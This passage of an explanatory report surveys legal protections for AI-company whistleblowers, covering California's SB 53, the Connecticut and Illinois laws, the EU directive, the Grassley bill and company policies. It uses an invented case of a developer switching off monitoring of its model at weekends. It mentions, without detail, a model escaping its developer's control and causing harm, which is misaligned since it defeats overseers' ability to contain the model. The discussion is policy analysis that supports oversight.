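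Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different preliminary decisions. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the measures challenged in her court, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic unlawfully for criticising its position in public. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Under the two rulings, Anthropic could not take Defense Department contracts but could work with other agencies during the litigation. Neither court made a final decision on whether the government had broken the law. Anthropic's leader nonetheless joined Trump and the heads of other AI companies in signing the White House accord on September 29.

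Anthropic was a supplier, not an overseer, but the limits it defended were safety decisions. Lin preliminarily found that this was retaliation and not just a change of supplier. Nobody appears to have measured whether the dispute affected the company's safety staff. Anthropic could afford to go to court within days of the formal designation, but a nonprofit evaluator that lost government work for a similar reason might have to accept the loss.

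## What the law now protects AI workers from

No single American law protects AI employees who raise safety concerns. An employee who loses her job after raising one may have a legal claim, depending on where she works, what her job is, what the concern was and whom she told.

An invented case shows how much these details matter. A researcher in San Francisco tests models for a frontier developer. She learns that the company saves computing power by switching off the monitoring of its newest model at weekends, while the model keeps working inside the company's network. No law forbids this, and the company has never promised not to do it. She believes the model could escape the company's control, so she emails an internal document about the practice to an outside evaluator. A week later the company dismisses her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

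### California

Most frontier developers are headquartered in California. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, identifies section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for their staff. It covers any employee who has reasonable cause to believe the employer has broken a law and reports it to the government or to someone with authority inside the company. It doesn't help the researcher, because the company broke no law.

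The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, added protection for workers who warn about some dangers that don't break the law. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to KPMG, and applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. That month, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have done this, though larger training runs since then have probably brought other companies under the law.

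SB 53 protects only "covered employees" from retaliation for reporting dangers. These are employees whose job includes judging or reducing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. LawAI points out that a court could read the definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few people on the safety team. Contractors and outside evaluators don't qualify, even though companies often hire contractors to test models.

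The danger must be specific, substantial and catastrophic. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophe at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. LawAI reads this as excluding a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, however large.

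A covered employee can take her concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem.

The researcher's job and the kind of concern she raised probably qualify under SB 53, though she would need reasonable grounds to think that an escape could do harm on that scale. Her claim fails because she told an outside evaluator. The law would have protected her if she had sent the same document to the attorney general or her manager. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would probably count as a federal authority, but the UK's AISI would not.

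If she had told her manager the day before she emailed the evaluator, she would have to show that her report to the manager more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. If she showed this, the company would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Her email to the evaluator is a plausible reason. The case could depend on whether the company had dismissed other people for similar emails.

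SB 53 could work much faster than the older federal laws, under which employees have often waited months or years for a decision. A judge can issue a temporary order against the company once the employee shows reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The judge must also consider whether the company's action would frighten other covered employees.

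It is less clear what money an employee could recover. SB 53 lets a court award attorney's fees, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an article by two whistleblower lawyers, criticises the law for not expressly allowing compensation for lost income or emotional distress. LawAI thinks employees could still get damages by suing. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in less than 11 minutes. A large developer that fails to publish a required safety document can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

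Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. An earlier version covered contractors, according to LawAI, but set the casualty threshold at 100 people instead of 50.

Employees in any job can still use section 1102.5 to report that a company has violated SB 53, for example by making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or failing to report an incident within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also follow the safety frameworks they publish. If such a company had promised in its framework to monitor its models at all times, switching off the monitoring would have been illegal, and any employee could have reported it to the attorney general. But this rule gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

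Those large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. They must give monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and share reports with their directors every quarter, except with any director a report accuses. An employee can use this channel if she raises her concern in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for it. An employee whose concern was sincere but poorly founded may therefore have no claim if her identity is revealed and the company retaliates.

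Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, and some AI staff seem to need this information. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson et al., 2025) quotes a respondent to an anonymous survey who knew of no government reporting channel and thought that using one would breach a confidentiality agreement. From January 2027, California's attorney general must report to the legislature each year on the disclosures the office has reviewed. These reports should provide the first official figures on how AI staff use such a law.

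### Connecticut, Illinois and New York

The whistleblower section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) took effect on October 1, 2026. It uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but its list of catastrophic risks does not include a model evading control, so the researcher would have to argue that the model, after evading control, might commit a cyberattack or another serious crime on its own.

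The Connecticut section doesn't specify whom a covered employee must tell, which might help her. But it bans rules, policies and contracts that let a developer punish people for reporting, without plainly banning the punishment itself. It also gives her no right to sue. The state's attorney general enforces it and can seek court orders and a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

The business lobby CBIA objects in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that Connecticut already protected employees who raise public safety concerns. The objection has some force, because the new section adds little for someone who has lost her job. Its main addition is an anonymous internal reporting channel, which large developers must set up by January 1, 2027.

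Illinois has passed a law that, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, takes effect on the same day. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows SB 53 on who can report which dangers, and adds the state's emergency management agency to the bodies that can receive reports. But it omits SB 53's rules on burden of proof, attorney's fees and temporary court orders, and sets penalties for other violations but not for retaliation. It also gives individuals no right to sue, so an employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the same legislation extends to good-faith reports that a company has broken the new law.

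From 2028, large developers in Illinois will have to hire independent auditors and show them whatever they reasonably need. If an employee gives an auditor a document on her own initiative, she still will not have reported to a recipient listed in the law.

The general laws of Illinois and New York protect more people than the AI laws do. LawAI notes that in Illinois any employee can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and that New York's law also protects contractors and covers reports of serious harm to even one person. Neither state requires the employer to have broken a law. New York's section 740 protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, so it would not protect the researcher's email to an evaluator either.

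She would have less protection in most other states. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states whose courts limit dismissals that violate public policy, but they say judges have required the employee to name a specific law the employer broke.

### The European Union

The EU covers AI whistleblowers under its general Whistleblower Directive of 2019 rather than a separate law for AI. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has applied the directive to reports of violations of the Act. Each member country implements the directive through its own law, so procedures and compensation vary.

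The directive covers many more people than SB 53, including former staff, job applicants, contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers. It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers SB 53's lack of such a rule a serious weakness, because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. Under the directive, if an outside evaluator's employee found a violation while testing a developer's model, the employee could report it, and the developer could not lawfully retaliate by ending the evaluator's contract early.

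To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe the information she reports is true. She can report it inside the company or to a public authority, in either order. She can go public if the authority doesn't act in time, usually within three months, or if she has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public. Once she shows that she reported a violation and then suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove it had a good reason unrelated to the report. In California, she must first show that her report contributed to the harm.

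If the researcher worked in Berlin, the directive would protect her for reporting violations of EU law, but not dangers in general. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, however, so switching off the monitoring might be illegal there. Some countries go further than the directive requires, such as France, where the law protects reports of threats to the public interest.

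Her second difficulty would be that a private email to the evaluator, an outside organisation, is not a report through the company's own channel, a report to an authority or a public disclosure. But the directive lets companies hire an outside body to run their reporting channel, so she would be safer if the evaluator had that role. European law would probably not help a researcher employed in San Francisco.

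### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower section. None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026. This Congress ends in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

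The Grassley bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, and reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal a company's AI technology. Sayidali and colleagues say that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. A researcher would find it much easier to show a substantial danger than a risk to more than 50 people.

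According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the bill would protect workers who report concerns to appropriate government officials or inside the company, but not those who go to the media or watchdog groups.

If she had told a government official, the bill would give her better remedies than SB 53 does. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, published by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, lists double back pay and legal fees. Bloomberg Government's article also lists reinstatement and damages, and says the bill covers independent contractors. No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force her into private arbitration.

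Delay could still be a problem. Wilson and colleagues recommend letting whistleblowers go to federal court if the Labor Department hasn't decided their case within 180 days. They cite John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower who waited nearly four years for OSHA to finish its investigation.

For now, federal law protects private AI staff mainly if their concern involves fraud against investors. When OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, they argued that the company had misled investors by not keeping its public safety promises. Wilson and colleagues point out that staff at a company that made no such promises could not use this argument, however dangerous its models were. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, says the commission has put less emphasis on enforcing its rule against agreements that stop people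 from contacting it.

The table shows how the researcher's case would go if she worked where each law applies.

| Law | Does a lawful danger count? | Does telling an outside evaluator count? | Would a report to the government have protected her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | No | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if catastrophic | No | Yes |
| Connecticut's AI law | Yes, if catastrophic, but escaping control is not enough | Unclear | Unclear |
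| Illinois's AI law, from January 2027 | Yes, if catastrophic | No | Yes, but with weak remedies |
| New York, section 740 | Yes | No | Yes, usually only if she told her employer first |
| EU directive and AI Act | No, unless national law goes further | Probably not | Only if the practice broke the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | No | Yes, if it becomes law |

### What companies promise

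Company policies can cover concerns that the law doesn't. OpenAI's revised Raising Concerns Policy, published in January (OpenAI, 2026), lets employees raise issues about AI safety, the law or the company's own rules, and prohibits retaliation against those who do. They can use an anonymous hotline or go to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some issues may go to a committee of the board. The policy still forbids employees from revealing trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure.

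The hypothetical researcher could have raised the weekend monitoring internally under such a policy without having to show that it risked a catastrophe. Emailing the document to an evaluator would probably have violated the policy.

The policy may be hard to enforce. AIWI's preliminary review found that the ban on retaliation may not be legally binding, and that the people who investigate complaints are not clearly separate from the company's lawyers, HR staff and executives. An employee could argue in court that the policy was part of her contract, but she might lose, and the company can rewrite the policy.

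As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI. Anthropic had shared details of its own policy and committed to publishing it. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public plan for managing serious risks, promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of it. It also ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

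AIWI also cites ratings from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. One of them covers whether companies have made clear that their confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't block safety reports. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0. The scores reflect what companies have written, not how they treat people who complain.

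A promise in a company's safety framework probably protects staff in California more than the same promise in a personnel policy. If a large developer breaks its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Employees can't collect that money, but section 1102.5 protects them if they report the violation.

SB 53 does not replace voluntary limits on non-disparagement agreements. The law protects only reports to the listed recipients, although Bloomberg Government's article says it stops companies from barring employees from speaking publicly. A company could probably still ask a departing employee never to criticise it in public, as OpenAI did until 2024, provided the agreement allowed all legally protected reports.

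### Trade secrets and dangerous information

The main objection to protecting disclosures is that they can do harm even when the employee means well. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring an employee who knows them. Companies would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a model's dangerous ability could also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it.

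Companies also need to trust their staff, as OpenAI argued after the October dismissals. If any employee could safely send any document to any outsider, a cautious company might let each person see only a small part of its work. Its safety staff would then find it harder to spot problems and to confirm each other's concerns.

Supporters of whistleblower laws reply that the law can limit who receives a report. Wilson and colleagues argue that giving a trade secret to a regulator in confidence doesn't give it to a competitor, and that few whistleblowers are known to have revealed trade secrets. They add that an employee can often describe a danger without explaining the technology. The researcher could have told the attorney general that nobody was monitoring the model at weekends without describing how the model worked.

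This answers the fear of leaks to rivals well, and SB 53 largely adopts it. The law exempts employees' reports from public records requests. Before sharing a report with other officials, the attorney general must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

Since 2016, federal trade secret law has given people immunity for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who uses SB 53 to report a danger that breaks no law therefore can't count on that immunity if her evidence contains a trade secret. A court might treat a lawsuit against her as illegal retaliation, but she would be taking a risk.

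Limiting reports to the government also helps only if the government can act on them. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The state offices also need access to specialists who can judge these reports, since the evaluator in the example would probably understand the document better than the officials receiving it.

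Lawmakers could extend protection to workers who report to cleared recipients, such as evaluators who have passed a security check and must keep what they receive confidential. California's new system for certifying AI evaluators could supply a list of such evaluators. Reporting to an evaluator would put the company at less risk than going to a reporter, and the worker would reach someone able to judge her evidence. But an evaluator can't order a company to change anything, and one that depends on the company for access might hesitate to pursue her report.

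### What the laws leave out

Foreign staff have an extra reason to stay silent. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change status or leave the country. SB 53 and the AI laws in Connecticut and Illinois do not extend that time, because only the federal government could. A quick court order restoring the worker's job might help, but damages awarded two years later would come too late.

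Unvested equity is another gap. SB 53 has no rule on shares that an employee loses when the company dismisses her. Its provision that a loss in the value of equity doesn't count as property damage concerns the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, not an employee's own shares. Under the Grassley bill, someone who earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for a year could get $600,000 in double back pay. That would not make up for losing $2 million in unvested shares unless a court counted them as lost pay or damages.

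Blacklisting is hard to prove because a company that rejects an applicant rarely has to explain why. The EU directive lists it as a form of retaliation, while SB 53 does not mention it. Wilson and colleagues say state laws often forbid employers to punish someone for whistleblowing in an earlier job, but these laws may not help a person whom nobody will hire. One AI employee they quote expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using official channels, and an employer can easily deny those too.

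SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. An employee who feared that a lawful military use of her company's model could kill many people would have to find protection elsewhere.

These laws regulate what employers do, so they don't protect AI staff from strangers. California requires most employers to have a plan for preventing violence at work, which could help keep an intruder out of an office lobby. Such a plan wouldn't stop someone from going to a researcher's home, and the laws that hide the addresses of judges and election officials generally don't cover employees of private AI companies.
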